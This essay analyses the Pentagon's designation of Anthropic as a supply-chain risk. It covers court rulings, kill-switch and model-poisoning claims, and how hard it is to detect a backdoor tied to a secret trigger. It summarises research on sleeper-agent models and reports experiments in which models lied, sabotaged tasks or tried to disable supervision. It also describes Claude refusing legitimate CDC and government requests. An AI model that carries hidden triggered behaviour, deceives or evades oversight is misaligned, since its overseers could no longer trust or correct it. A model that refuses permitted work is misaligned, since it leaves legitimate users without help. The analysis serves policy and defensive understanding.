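Ramasamy is an interested witness, but the government was better placed than anyone to contradict the declaration, because the models ran on the Pentagon's own systems. A log of traffic to Anthropic, or testimony from an engineer who could describe the connection, would have contradicted it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no such evidence in the record, not even a general description of how Anthropic might disable Claude, and the government did not argue that Michael's memo put the point in dispute. The only supporting document from before the February 27 announcement was a vendor's preliminary due diligence report, and Judge Lin found no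 evidence of the alleged risks in it either.

A buyer who still had doubts could cut a test copy off from every outside connection and run it for a few months. If the copy keeps working, it does not need the supplier's permission to run. Anthropic could still stop selling new models or supporting old ones. That would hurt the Pentagon only gradually, because the installed copy would keep working while officials looked for a replacement.

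A connection alone would not let Anthropic alter Claude in the middle of an operation. A model's behavior comes from a very large file of numbers set during training, and changing the behavior means overwriting the file. Anthropic cannot patch Claude the way companies patch ordinary software, and a replacement model would have to pass testing first.

The Pentagon can check this too. A standard technique reduces any file to a short code, or fingerprint, that changes if even one digit in the file changes. If the fingerprint of the working copy matches the one that testers approved, nobody has altered the model. Its answers may still change if someone rewrites its standing instructions or connects it to different software, but the people who run the system control both.

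Drift is a problem in machine learning, but Michael's version of it does not fit Claude Gov. A service that its developer keeps updating can get worse at a task without warning. A fixed model does not change in this way, but its knowledge ages, and users start asking about weapons or places that its training did not cover. A tester can distinguish the two problems by putting the same questions to the model every month, alongside new ones. If scores on the old questions hold steady while scores on the new ones fall, the model's knowledge is out of date. The remedy is a newer model from the same supplier or another one, so this kind of drift makes the Pentagon more dependent on updates. The government eventually shifted its argument to that dependence.

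### How the government's claim changed

On March 17, in a declaration opposing Anthropic's request for an injunction, Michael wrote that the company's leaders were reasonably likely to "alter or even shut off" the Pentagon's use of Claude before or during a military operation, and warned of grave consequences if Anthropic interfered during one. This was the strongest version of the live-interference claim, and it would have justified almost any emergency measure if it had been true.

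A week later, Michael's second declaration, dated March 24, dropped that claim. Its section on Anthropic's access to and control of its model on Pentagon systems described only one danger, which came from model updates. By the summer the government was telling Judge Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Its briefs described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly change a new version in advance so that it followed the company's own moral and policy judgments.

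*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff's (2026) live diary, paraphrases the exchanges at the July 30 hearing. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, argued that the government had shifted its case to the period before deployment only after the company showed that it had no control afterward. Judge Lin agreed that the justifications had shifted.

The change may have an innocent explanation. Officials may have misunderstood how Anthropic delivers its models, learned from the company's filings that they were mistaken, and dropped the part that was wrong. The concern about new versions had also appeared earlier, in Michael's memo, which mentioned an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" that might introduce vulnerabilities, although Judge Lin considered this a secondary point in the memo. Whether the shift is a sign of pretext depends on other evidence about what officials believed in February.

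Even on the innocent reading, the new claim is much less urgent than the old one. If Anthropic could switch Claude off at any moment, every day of delay would put soldiers at risk. But a danger in the next version can't cause harm until the Pentagon installs it, and the government did not dispute that the Pentagon decides when to do that. Judge Lin relied on this in finding that no emergency justified skipping a hearing.

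The old claim persisted in public debate after it was withdrawn. On May 19, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) still described the Pentagon's position as a fear that the company might pull the plug at any time. At that day's hearing before the D.C. Circuit, Judge Katsas told the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time" and asked about the model's unpredictability instead. Katsas said it made no difference whether the court looked at the current model or the one the military would need next, because "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today."

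### Hidden behavior in a new version

Michael's memo did not separate two meanings of "backdoor." One is a secret way into a system, and Ramasamy's evidence about access answers that concern. The other is behavior that a developer trains into a model and that appears only under particular conditions. The developer would need no access after delivery to do this, because the training would be finished before the customer received the model. The behavior would then remain, because the model never changes.

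The supplier has all the access it needs to alter a future version. In Parloff's account, James Harlow, the government's lawyer in California, argued on July 30 that the army can take a rifle apart to see whether it meets the specification, but nobody can do that with a model this large and opaque. He said that Anthropic knows more about its models than any customer does, that nothing stops it from adopting new policies and building them in, and that with each new version it could add a guardrail, a built-in limit on what the model will do, without telling the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government reported that Sharon Swingle, arguing for the government in Washington, had raised the same fear in May, of red lines embedded in the software "that the government isn't aware of".

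Judge Lin asked Harlow whether drones were any different, since a later shipment might contain a component that made them self-destruct. Her written answer relied on the tests that the Pentagon and the cloud companies run before each deployment. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability planted by Anthropic, and it did not say that its audit of the company's existing technology had found wrongdoing.

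That is a fair criticism of the government's evidence. But it does not establish that the tests would catch a careful saboteur, and the government's best technical argument may be one it barely developed. The Pentagon's tests and the cloud companies' tests also deserve different weight. Judge Lin did not name the cloud companies, but the ownership disclosure in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists Google and Amazon Web Services as holders of at least 10 percent of Anthropic's stock. If either company did some of the testing, a skeptical official would reasonably trust the Pentagon's own results more.

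Proof that a planted behavior exists could come from a tester who happens to trigger it, an employee who comes forward, or material in the developer's training records that shouldn't be there. Proving that no such behavior exists is much harder.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a new version of a model has a hidden fault that shows on 1 request in 10,000. A tester who sends one random request has a 0.9999 chance of missing it. The chance is 0.9999 × 0.9999 for two independent requests and 0.9999ⁿ for *n* requests. In general, if the fault shows on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance of missing it in *n* independent random tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

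A tester who runs 10,000 tests has a 37 percent chance of never seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tries. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs about 30,000 tests, or roughly 3 divided by the fault rate.

| How often the fault shows | Chance that 10,000 random tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 request in 100 | Practically zero | About 300 |
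| 1 in 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | About 3,000,000 |

If 10,000 random tests turn up no fault, an official can be 95 percent confident only that the fault rate is below about 3 in 10,000. On a large system, that still leaves room for many failures. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) reports that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. If each user sent one request a day to a model with a fault rate of 1 in 10,000, the fault would occur about 130 times a day.

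These figures assume that the test requests resemble real ones and that testers recognize the fault when they trigger it. A crash is easy to recognize, but a slightly wrong estimate of a ship's position may look correct. If testers spot only half of the faults they trigger, they need about 60,000 tests instead of 30,000.

The method still works well for accidental faults, because more tests steadily increase confidence. A planted fault can defeat it, because the saboteur can tie the fault to a secret trigger that rarely or never appears in ordinary requests. The model then behaves perfectly in every test that lacks the trigger, so the saboteur controls the fault rate that testers measure.

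If the trigger were one particular eight-digit number, it would be one of 100 million possibilities. Even if every test request contained a random eight-digit number, 10,000 tests would have only a 1-in-10,000 chance of including the trigger, and a tester would need about 300 million tests for a 95 percent chance. Real tests would do worse, because most would contain no such number and the tester would not know to look for one. Running more tests of the same kind would help very little.

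A secret trigger does nothing until it reaches the model. Anthropic cannot type into the Pentagon's systems or see what its users type, so it could not send the cue when it wanted Claude to fail. It would have to choose a cue that military work would produce by itself, such as a place name or a kind of mission, or find an indirect way of getting the cue to the model. Realistic exercises can include cues of the first kind, so testers who rehearse the operations they expect to run have a better chance of finding the trigger than the eight-digit example suggests, although they cannot rehearse every possible operation.

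### Experiments on planted behavior

Researchers have deliberately built models with hidden bad behavior for experiments, and some of the best-known work comes from Anthropic itself. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a certain cue appeared in the prompt, and badly once it did. They then applied standard safety training methods, but the hidden behavior persisted, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training, which provokes bad behavior and trains the model against it, taught the models to recognize their cue more precisely, so they appeared safer even though the hidden behavior remained.

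Those experiments showed that safety training may leave planted behavior in place, but they did not measure how well a determined outsider could find it. Marks and colleagues came closer in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting known errors in the automatic scoring used in training, then gave it to four teams who knew neither the aim nor how the model had acquired it. Three teams found the aim, using methods that included searching the training data, studying the model's internal workings and probing its behavior. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, failed.

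The experiment was small, with one model and four teams, and the aim influenced the model's behavior broadly, which probably made it easier to find than a fault triggered only by a single cue. Still, the difference in access is directly relevant to the Pentagon's position, because the testing Judge Lin described, sending prompts and comparing the answers, is much closer to what the fourth team could do. This gives some scientific support to Harlow's complaint that the department cannot look under the hood, though better access would partly address it.

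Some of the risk exists even if no one intends sabotage. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Their memorandum collects experiments in which models, pursuing goals their developers did not intend, sabotaged tasks, leaked information, lied, or tried to disable the mechanisms that supervised them. The memorandum cautions that behavior in artificial tests designed to provoke it does not mean a model will act that way in real use.

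It recommends that the government treat an AI model on a sensitive network much as it treats an employee with a clearance. Agencies would test a model under hostile conditions before giving it access, monitor it continuously afterward, and keep means of containing it if something goes wrong. On this view, passing a test at the time of purchase is not enough, because an agency has to keep checking that the model is reliable. Monitoring also partly addresses the trigger problem. Tests may never include the secret cue, but if the fault appears in use, monitoring gives the agency a chance to catch it and limit the damage.

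### Refusals that come from training

In September, Judge Katsas of the D.C. Circuit majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to stop it from performing certain tasks, as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic Over Who Controls* (2026) reports that Katsas called the manipulation of Claude's function a "certainty" rather than a risk, because Anthropic shapes Claude this way deliberately. The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would extend these restrictions to functions that the department considered necessary and covered by its contract.

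The claim that the supplier could do this is hard to dispute. A developer can cause refusals through its ordinary control over training, without network access. Anthropic could train its next model to refuse more tasks than the current one does.

The majority also described the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). "Shutting down" is a loose description of a refusal, since a model that refuses one request is still running and will answer the next. The phrase fits better when the model is used for a task with many steps. If software gives Claude twenty steps and Claude declines the ninth, the whole task may stop, which for the officer relying on it has the same effect as a shutdown.

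*Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (PJ Media, 2026) reports that, according to the appellate record, Claude had already declined government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. It adds that Anthropic developed Claude Gov to handle more national security work. An often-cited refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the commercial model, not Claude Gov. In California, Anthropic presented evidence that, outside the contract talks, its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. These accounts are easier to reconcile if most of the refusals came from models that Anthropic had not adapted for government work. In that case, the refusals are good evidence that trained restrictions can interfere with legitimate tasks, but weaker evidence that Claude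 Gov would have failed in combat.

Spillover is a real technical problem, and it would get worse if Anthropic tried to enforce its two contractual prohibitions through training. A model usually receives only the request, without its larger purpose. A list of phone numbers to sort could be part of mass surveillance or of the search for one kidnapped soldier. A model trained to refuse anything that might be surveillance would also refuse much lawful work, but an agency could get most surveillance past a model that refused only obvious cases by splitting it into harmless-looking requests. Training would therefore be a poor way to enforce the contract, so Anthropic has reason not to try it, and the Pentagon would have reason to worry if it did.

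Unlike planted sabotage, refusals are easy to find. If a new version refuses 1 legitimate request in 20, a hundred realistic tests have a 99.4 percent chance of producing at least one refusal, and the tester can see it at once because the model declines in plain words. Testers can count refusals for each type of mission and reject a version that refuses too often. They will miss some, since real operations produce requests that nobody thought of in advance, and a rare refusal at a bad moment could lead to deaths.

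An undisclosed refusal falls between these cases. If Anthropic trained a new restriction into Claude without disclosing it, ordinary mission tests would probably reveal it, provided it applied to tasks the military regularly performs. To escape notice, the restriction would have to be narrow or depend on a cue. A better-hidden restriction would affect operations less often, unless the company could also make the cue appear at the right time.

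### Whether the risk is particular to Anthropic

Judge Rao's term "black box" accurately describes Claude, since nobody, including Anthropic, can read a model's parameters and list everything it will do. The term also describes competing models, as Axios noted in its report of the hearing and as the government conceded in California.

Harlow, for the government, answered Judge Lin's question about drones by arguing that AI is different in kind from hardware and even from traditional software. He had a point, because a model is harder to inspect than a drone and the Pentagon needs new models often. But that is a reason to treat AI developers more strictly than drone makers, not to treat one AI developer more strictly than the others. Mongan replied that every frontier developer, meaning every company building the most advanced models, has the same privileged access to its own product, and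 that all AI models have guardrails. Judge Lin went further and wrote that many suppliers of defense technology could try to slip an unwanted function into an update.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" has the same problem, because it covers every developer that trains its models to refuse some requests. Signing an "all lawful uses" clause does not change how a model behaves, so a competitor that accepted the clause might still deliver a model that refuses a lawful request. The Pentagon would have a stronger contractual claim against that competitor, which would be of some use afterwards, but the claim would not help the officer whose request the model refused.

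Anthropic may differ from other developers in how likely it is to use the ability they all share. Swingle told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, replied that the company had no wish to second-guess military operations and could not alter its tools without the military's permission. The claim that Anthropic could not alter its tools holds for models already in use. For a new version, the need for permission protects the Pentagon only if the Pentagon can find out what it is agreeing to install.

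Testing alone cannot settle this kind of disagreement. Suppose one official thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that Anthropic would hide sabotage in its next model, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 5. If the available tests would catch such sabotage half the time and the model passes, the first official should lower the estimate to about 1 in 2,000 and the second to about 1 in 9. Their estimates still differ by a factor of roughly 200 because they started with different opinions of the company. Michael's evidence for the more suspicious view was the company's behavior in the months before the label.

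## Whether the supplier's conduct shows a threat or a disagreement

In his March 2 memo, Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic had gone from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an unacceptable national security threat while the two sides were still bargaining. His reasons were that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asserted a role in approving operations, become hostile in the press, and questioned the military's use of Claude during active operations. The government's court briefs added that Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025.

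None of these incidents is an act of tampering. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had identified no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic had tried or planned to interfere with the Pentagon's operations. The incidents are circumstantial evidence, but they should not be dismissed for that reason. Competent saboteurs hide their plans, so security officials often have to judge a supplier by indirect signs.

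### What assessors look for

Official guidance describes the signs of a threat fairly consistently. A 2010 Senate committee report on the law that became Section 3252 warned of "counterfeit or malicious code and other defects introduced by suppliers". The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that Congress created in FASCSA, lists more specific factors in its regulations, including foreign ownership, control or influence; a product's access to data and systems; the integrity of its components; and the supplier's ability to deliver as expected.

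Foreign control matters because a hostile government can order a company to do things its managers would otherwise refuse. A company that hides its owners, or a function of its product, gives assessors reason to doubt everything else it has told them. Past tampering is the most direct evidence of a threat. Unexplained access, such as a remote connection the product does not need, gives a supplier the means to do harm and makes an assessor ask why the supplier wanted that access.

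There was little evidence against Anthropic on these points. Judge Lin's order records no claim that a foreign power owned or controlled the company, and the large shareholders it disclosed, Google and Amazon, are American. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and written them into contracts. The government did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had uncovered tampering, and Anthropic had no access to the models the Pentagon was running.

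The council's factor about delivering as expected favors the Pentagon more. A supplier can fail to deliver without hostile intent, and most of the government's objections to Anthropic concern whether the company and its product would be available when needed.

### The refusals at the CDC

In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from CDC staff. This may have happened because Anthropic trains Claude not to help anyone make biological weapons, and a disease researcher's question about a dangerous germ can look much like a weapon maker's.

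The government took the refusals to show that Anthropic's restrictions had already stopped a federal agency from doing legitimate work. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that such refusals mattered. Judge Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had blocked tasks requested by government users "on more than one occasion".

Anthropic says the CDC was using a product built for the general public, and that the company worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem once it knew. During the contract talks, Anthropic told the Pentagon that the issue was "now almost resolved". Judge Lin found no indication that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent, or was unhappy with how Anthropic handled them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the appeals court relied on the refusals even though Anthropic later resolved them.

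The episode provides almost no evidence of sabotage, because the refusals were visible and the company helped to remove them. It is also poor evidence of a disagreement, since nobody at the CDC seems to have been arguing with Anthropic about policy. But it counts against Claude's reliability. An agency had run into restrictions meant for somebody else, and the problem was still only "almost" solved when Anthropic described it to the Pentagon. Such a delay could be serious in an epidemic.

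The episode also gives some idea of how Anthropic behaves when restrictions it trained into its model get in a government customer's way. It treated the refusals as a fault to correct, which one would not expect from a company trying to impose its views through the model.

### A question about a military operation

The last item on Michael's list, which he said compounded all the others, was that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. In his March 17 declaration, he said he was referring to a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a company that supplies the Pentagon with software for its operations. RedState reports that the appellate record includes media reports, submitted by Anthropic, that identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

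Michael wrote that the contract with the Pentagon's main contractor "clearly permitted" this use of Claude. By his account, the supplier was second-guessing a live operation that its own terms allowed.

Anthropic says it had no objection. Amodei told the Pentagon this before the designation, and the government did not dispute that he had. He also wrote in his February 26 public statement that the company had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". Judge Lin noted that the administrative record contains no explanation of what the executive was asking about, and that Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the operation.

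Much depends on what the executive said. A customer should want to hear doubts about whether Claude could do the task well. A moral objection to the operation would lend more support to the government's fear, particularly if it came from someone with influence over how Anthropic trains its models. The Pentagon could presumably have found out by asking the software company that heard the comment.

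Michael and the D.C. Circuit majority also described the episode differently. Michael said the contract clearly permitted the use of Claude in the operation, while Katsas described a dispute over whether the contract's prohibitions barred it, which left the Pentagon uncertain how the model would perform. If Michael was right, the contract had already settled the matter in the Pentagon's favor, and if Katsas was right, the wording was unclear, which is a good reason to rewrite it. The model itself did nothing unexpected in either account.

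The question gives no evidence about tampering, and it is only weak evidence of a disagreement, because Amodei disowned any objection. The Pentagon could still reasonably worry about the next operation, since a chief executive's reassurance about one mission does not guarantee that nobody at the company will object to another.

### The telephone call

Michael's charge that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain" goes back to a contract meeting on December 4, 2025. In his March 24 declaration, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of the two prohibitions.

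If that was a firm demand, it is the most troubling of the incidents. An officer under attack cannot wait for a software executive to answer the phone. The executive would also know less about the situation than the officer and bear no responsibility for the result.

Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the two restrictions. The administrative record contains the emails and draft contract language that Amodei and Michael exchanged from that day on. In one of them, dated January 15, Amodei explained the company's proposals in detail and wrote that they came from its understanding of how its models behave, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. If Anthropic had demanded a veto by telephone, three months of drafts would probably show some trace of it.

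Michael has also described the conversation more mildly. In a March reply on X, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, he wrote that 15 witnesses had heard Amodei say he "would consider an exception". He was responding to testimony from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and complained that she had attended only 20 minutes of four months of negotiations. He may be right that she was badly placed to know. But a willingness to consider exceptions is a concession, because without it the prohibition would hold in every emergency. Amodei could easily have thought he was being flexible while a Pentagon official felt insulted.

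On either account, Anthropic wanted the final say over two uses of its product, and the Pentagon found that intolerable. This is a serious disagreement. The episode also supports the charge of unreliability, because an exception that depends on reaching a company by phone is of little use in combat. It doesn't support the charge of sabotage, since a supplier that planned to disable a system in secret would have no reason to ask the customer to call first.

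### Public criticism

In his memo, Michael complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon and had used the negotiations for publicity. In his January essay, Amodei had called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". An official who had been bargaining with him in good faith can't have enjoyed reading this in the middle of the talks.

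Each side was irritated with the other. Amodei complained in his emails about public statements by senior officials, and he and Michael both wrote about the "noise" in the press. Newspapers were also quoting Hegseth.

The government later cited a harsher message, which Amodei sent to employees on February 27, hours after the Pentagon announced that it was cutting ties. He was writing about a deal that Anthropic's rival OpenAI had just made with the department. He called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" and some of the public statements about it "straight up lies". The message cannot have been among Hegseth's reasons for the designation, because he signed the designation on March 3 and The Information, a technology news site, published the message the next day.

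One can reasonably argue that hostility of this kind is a security matter. People who investigate insider threats, meaning harm done by someone with legitimate access, treat a grievance as a warning sign because an angry employee is more dangerous than a contented one. By extension, a company that thinks its customer is lying and abusing its power might be tempted to act against that customer.

But grievances are far more common than sabotage. Suppliers often dispute payment, specifications and lost bids with the government, sometimes in the newspapers. The bitterest document also came after the government had announced the punishment, when any company is likely to be angry. If the government could use a supplier's anger at a label to justify the label, suppliers could not contest labels safely.

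Public criticism is good evidence that the two sides disagreed, which nobody doubted, but it helps an assessor very little in judging whether Claude would work. Deciding whether the criticism was the government's real reason for acting requires different evidence, about the government's conduct.

### What the earlier vetting established

In contrast to these incidents, the Pentagon examined Anthropic over a long period and approved of what it found. It granted the Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, approved Claude's cloud security and signed the agreement worth up to $200 million. In August 2025, the General Services Administration also arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

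These approvals differ in their value as evidence. A facility clearance involves a review of who owns and runs a company and whether it can protect secrets, so it is strong evidence against foreign control and careless security. Cloud certification covers how well a service protects the data inside it, so it is relevant to the risk of theft. Neither tests whether a model will refuse an urgent request or whether its developer has trained a hidden behavior into it. The contract shows mainly that officials thought Claude was worth paying for.

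Vetting also covers only the past, so an earlier clearance cannot disprove Michael's claim that Anthropic became a threat over the winter. But if the Pentagon had seen the danger growing, someone would probably have written it down. Judge Lin found that before March 2, 2026, the department had not identified any potential supply-chain risk from the company. The due diligence report that the government produced from before the announcement is dated February 26, two days after Hegseth threatened the designation.

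Amodei's repeated offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier is evidence about what Anthropic wanted. A saboteur needs access to the system, and Anthropic was offering to give it up. A cunning saboteur might make the offer expecting the customer to refuse, but the Pentagon could have easily tested this by accepting. The offer is less reassuring about reliability, because the department did not finish removing Claude until October, seven months after the label, and help with such a long transition would not meet an officer's immediate need for a function that Anthropic forbids.

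By late September, no judge who had ruled on the merits had found that Anthropic meant any harm. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that at the May 19 hearing, Judge Henderson said that "for the life of me" she could not see any evidence of maliciousness. When she asked the company's lawyer whether she had missed anything that made it a "bad actor", he said no. Katsas, who ruled the other way, wrote that the court had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". He added that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

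### Whether a commander can depend on Anthropic

The government's best argument is about reliability and does not depend on Anthropic having bad intentions. A weapon or intelligence system is useful to a commander only if it works at the right moment, and military plans rely on knowing that it will. Anthropic reserved the right to rule out certain uses. Terms such as "mass surveillance" and "autonomous" have unclear boundaries, so someone has to decide whether a particular use falls within them, and doubtful cases are most likely to come up during an operation, when there is no time to settle them.

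Even if the supplier is sincere, or right, the commander has to plan for the chance that it will object, alarm a contractor, or build its view into the next version. Armed forces make one person answerable for each decision, and a company with a say in that decision does not answer to anyone in uniform. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Michael wrote on X that it would reassure troops because it kept companies' views out of the chain of command, according to MeriTalk. An early Lawfare analysis criticized Hegseth's measures but granted that Claude raised "some concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's point of view.

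The D.C. Circuit majority accepted this argument on September 25, relying on Claude's trained restrictions, its past refusals and the uncertainty over the overseas operation. The ruling was still in force in late November while Anthropic sought a rehearing.

Anthropic's first answer is that the two prohibitions were only written terms. If the company had objected in the middle of an operation, it would have done so by letter or phone, and Claude would have kept working. The commander could have continued the operation and left the legal dispute for later. This answer is nearly complete for an installed model.

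It does not cover the next version, where the question is whether Anthropic would be willing to move its prohibitions from the contract into the training. The company's conduct suggests it would not. It gave Pentagon users a looser policy than the public, worked to clear up the CDC's refusals, and left the two prohibitions to the contract throughout. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and a company that feels this strongly and loses the argument over the contract has some motive to get its way by other means. That motive would be stronger in a company that had signed the "all lawful uses" clause under pressure than in one that still had its limits in writing, so the Pentagon's demand would have made the danger it feared a little more likely.

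Another answer is that Anthropic stated its restrictions openly. A truck maker may tell the army that a truck cannot carry more than ten tons, and a commander who knows this sends heavier loads on something else. Anthropic's prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare was partly a warning of this kind, since Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the task. The majority's example of a defense system that might "fail to engage" fits these restrictions poorly. The contract already barred the Pentagon from building a system on Claude that would select and kill people by itself, and the prohibition did not apply if a human was to make the decision.

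The truck comparison does not fit the other prohibition, on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic objected to such surveillance largely because of what it would do to Americans, and no improvement in Claude would remove that objection. A battlefield commander overseas would rarely need it, but an intelligence officer might want to search a large dataset that includes Americans, and could not know in advance whether Anthropic would call that mass surveillance. Openness about terms helps a user only as far as the terms are clear, so the government's argument is strongest in these borderline cases.

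The Pentagon had also worked under the same restrictions for two years. Judge Lin gave this considerable weight, because during that time officials cleared the company, praised its product and showed no sign of distrust. The government can fairly reply that its needs had changed, since a limit that is harmless while analysts are trying out a new tool may be a real problem once the tool is part of a system that helps pick targets. That is a sound reason to want new terms, but the change was in what the Pentagon wanted, and Anthropic was offering fewer restrictions than before.

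The months after the label tested Anthropic's conduct harder than the two years before it. The United States went to war with Iran on February 28, and the military kept using Claude in the war while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon and losing customers. Anthropic then had a motive to withdraw its cooperation or interfere, but when Judge Lin ruled on August 27, six months after the war began, the government could not point to an attempt. Because Anthropic could not reach the installed models, its good behavior is weaker evidence of its intentions than it would be if the company had been able to misbehave. Still, Anthropic had not stopped officers from using Claude, even while it was in open conflict with the Pentagon.

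## Whether the stated reason is the real one

Emil Michael may have sincerely believed on March 2 that Anthropic could switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. If he did, his memo was mistaken but honest. Pretext is a separate fault, which means giving one reason for a decision and acting on another. It can spoil a decision even when there were good reasons for it. To detect pretext, an assessor asks whether people who believed the stated reason would have behaved as these officials did.

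### The census case

The Supreme Court set the legal standard in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask whether people were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Court accepted that Ross had the power to add the question and had weighed the evidence reasonably.

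The Supreme Court sent back Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the census because internal documents did not match his explanation that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Ross had started pushing for the question about a week after taking office, when nobody had mentioned voting rights. His staff then looked for a department that would ask for the data. They turned to the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers only after trying homeland security and immigration officials without success.

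The ruling still allows officials to start with a preference, ask another department for support, and have unstated reasons alongside the stated one. Judges normally accept the official explanation and inquire into other motives only on strong evidence of bad faith. But they need not accept a "disconnect between the decision made and the explanation given", a phrase Judge Lin quoted in her August order for the Northern District of California. In the census case the justices relied on the whole sequence of events, so a court following them has to weigh all the evidence together.

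### Announcement before analysis

On Friday, February 27, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic, and added, "This decision is final." He did not ask his staff to consider whether the company was a risk. Michael finished his memo on Monday, and Hegseth signed the determination on Tuesday.

Apart from the vendor's report of February 26, every document the government offered in support of the label either dated from March 2 or 3 or came from the lawsuit itself. At the July 30 hearing, according to Parloff, Judge Lin told the government's lawyer, James Harlow, that she saw nothing in the record as of February 27 about whether Anthropic posed a threat. He answered that she should evaluate the president's post on its face.

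The government replied that a secretary may hold a view before the paperwork is written. It cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court let the Biden administration end a policy of making asylum seekers wait in Mexico, even though officials had wanted that result from the start. The principle is sound. Michael had also been dealing with Anthropic for three months, and someone who knows a subject can write four pages over a weekend without making anything up.

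But in that case the agency had already studied the question once and spent six weeks studying it again, which the Court thought was long enough for a real reconsideration. The Pentagon had never examined the question before, and it produced the factual basis for the label in one business day.

The government's lawyers then made the problem worse by writing in a brief that "there is no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action". That helped them argue that the steps he skipped made no difference, but it also suggests that no analysis written after February 27 could have changed his mind. Hegseth may have decided for exactly the reason Michael later wrote down, but a memo written on Monday is poor evidence of why he decided the previous Friday. His own words that Friday are better evidence.

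### The author of the risk assessment

Michael had spent the winter trying to get Anthropic to accept the "all lawful uses" clause. After Anthropic refused, he also wrote the assessment of how dangerous the company was. Pentagon rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, who had no part in the negotiation.

Michael said in a court declaration that after several reorganizations in 2025, his office had taken over AI-related supply-chain assessments because of its expertise. This is plausible, since a research office probably knows more about language models than an intelligence office does. Judge Lin noted that Michael did not say the intelligence under secretary was unavailable, or that anyone had changed the rules.

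The explanation would also be more convincing if the expert assessment had been right about the technology. Its main claim was that Anthropic could interfere during operations, and the government dropped it within weeks. An intelligence official with no stake in the talks might have asked how Anthropic could reach a model on a classified network, and would have had less reason to read a rejected contract clause as hostility.

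Authorship is only a moderate sign of pretext, because departments often take shortcuts and an honest shortcut would look the same on paper. It matters more here because no other analysis supported the label, and the file contains no review of Michael's reasoning by the two officials who signed the recommendation.

### What the announcement said about motive

Courts usually discount the harsh things officials often say about companies outside their official orders. In a 2026 case about federal employee unions, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, decided that hostile talking points issued alongside an executive order did not prove retaliation. Judge Lin distinguished that case because here the officials had put the hostile words in the orders themselves.

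Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and promised to move to "a better and more patriotic service". President Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Neither wrote that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude, although Hegseth was announcing a finding about sabotage. Michael's memo, which is in the formal file, includes some of the same complaints in its passages on Anthropic's public relations and conduct in the press.

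Judge Katsas read Hegseth's post differently in the D.C. Circuit ruling of September 25. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he wrote that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether executive action is lawful. He saw a business complaint behind the rhetoric. Hegseth had demanded access to the models "for every LAWFUL purpose", called the episode a textbook case of how not to do business with the Pentagon, and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over operations.

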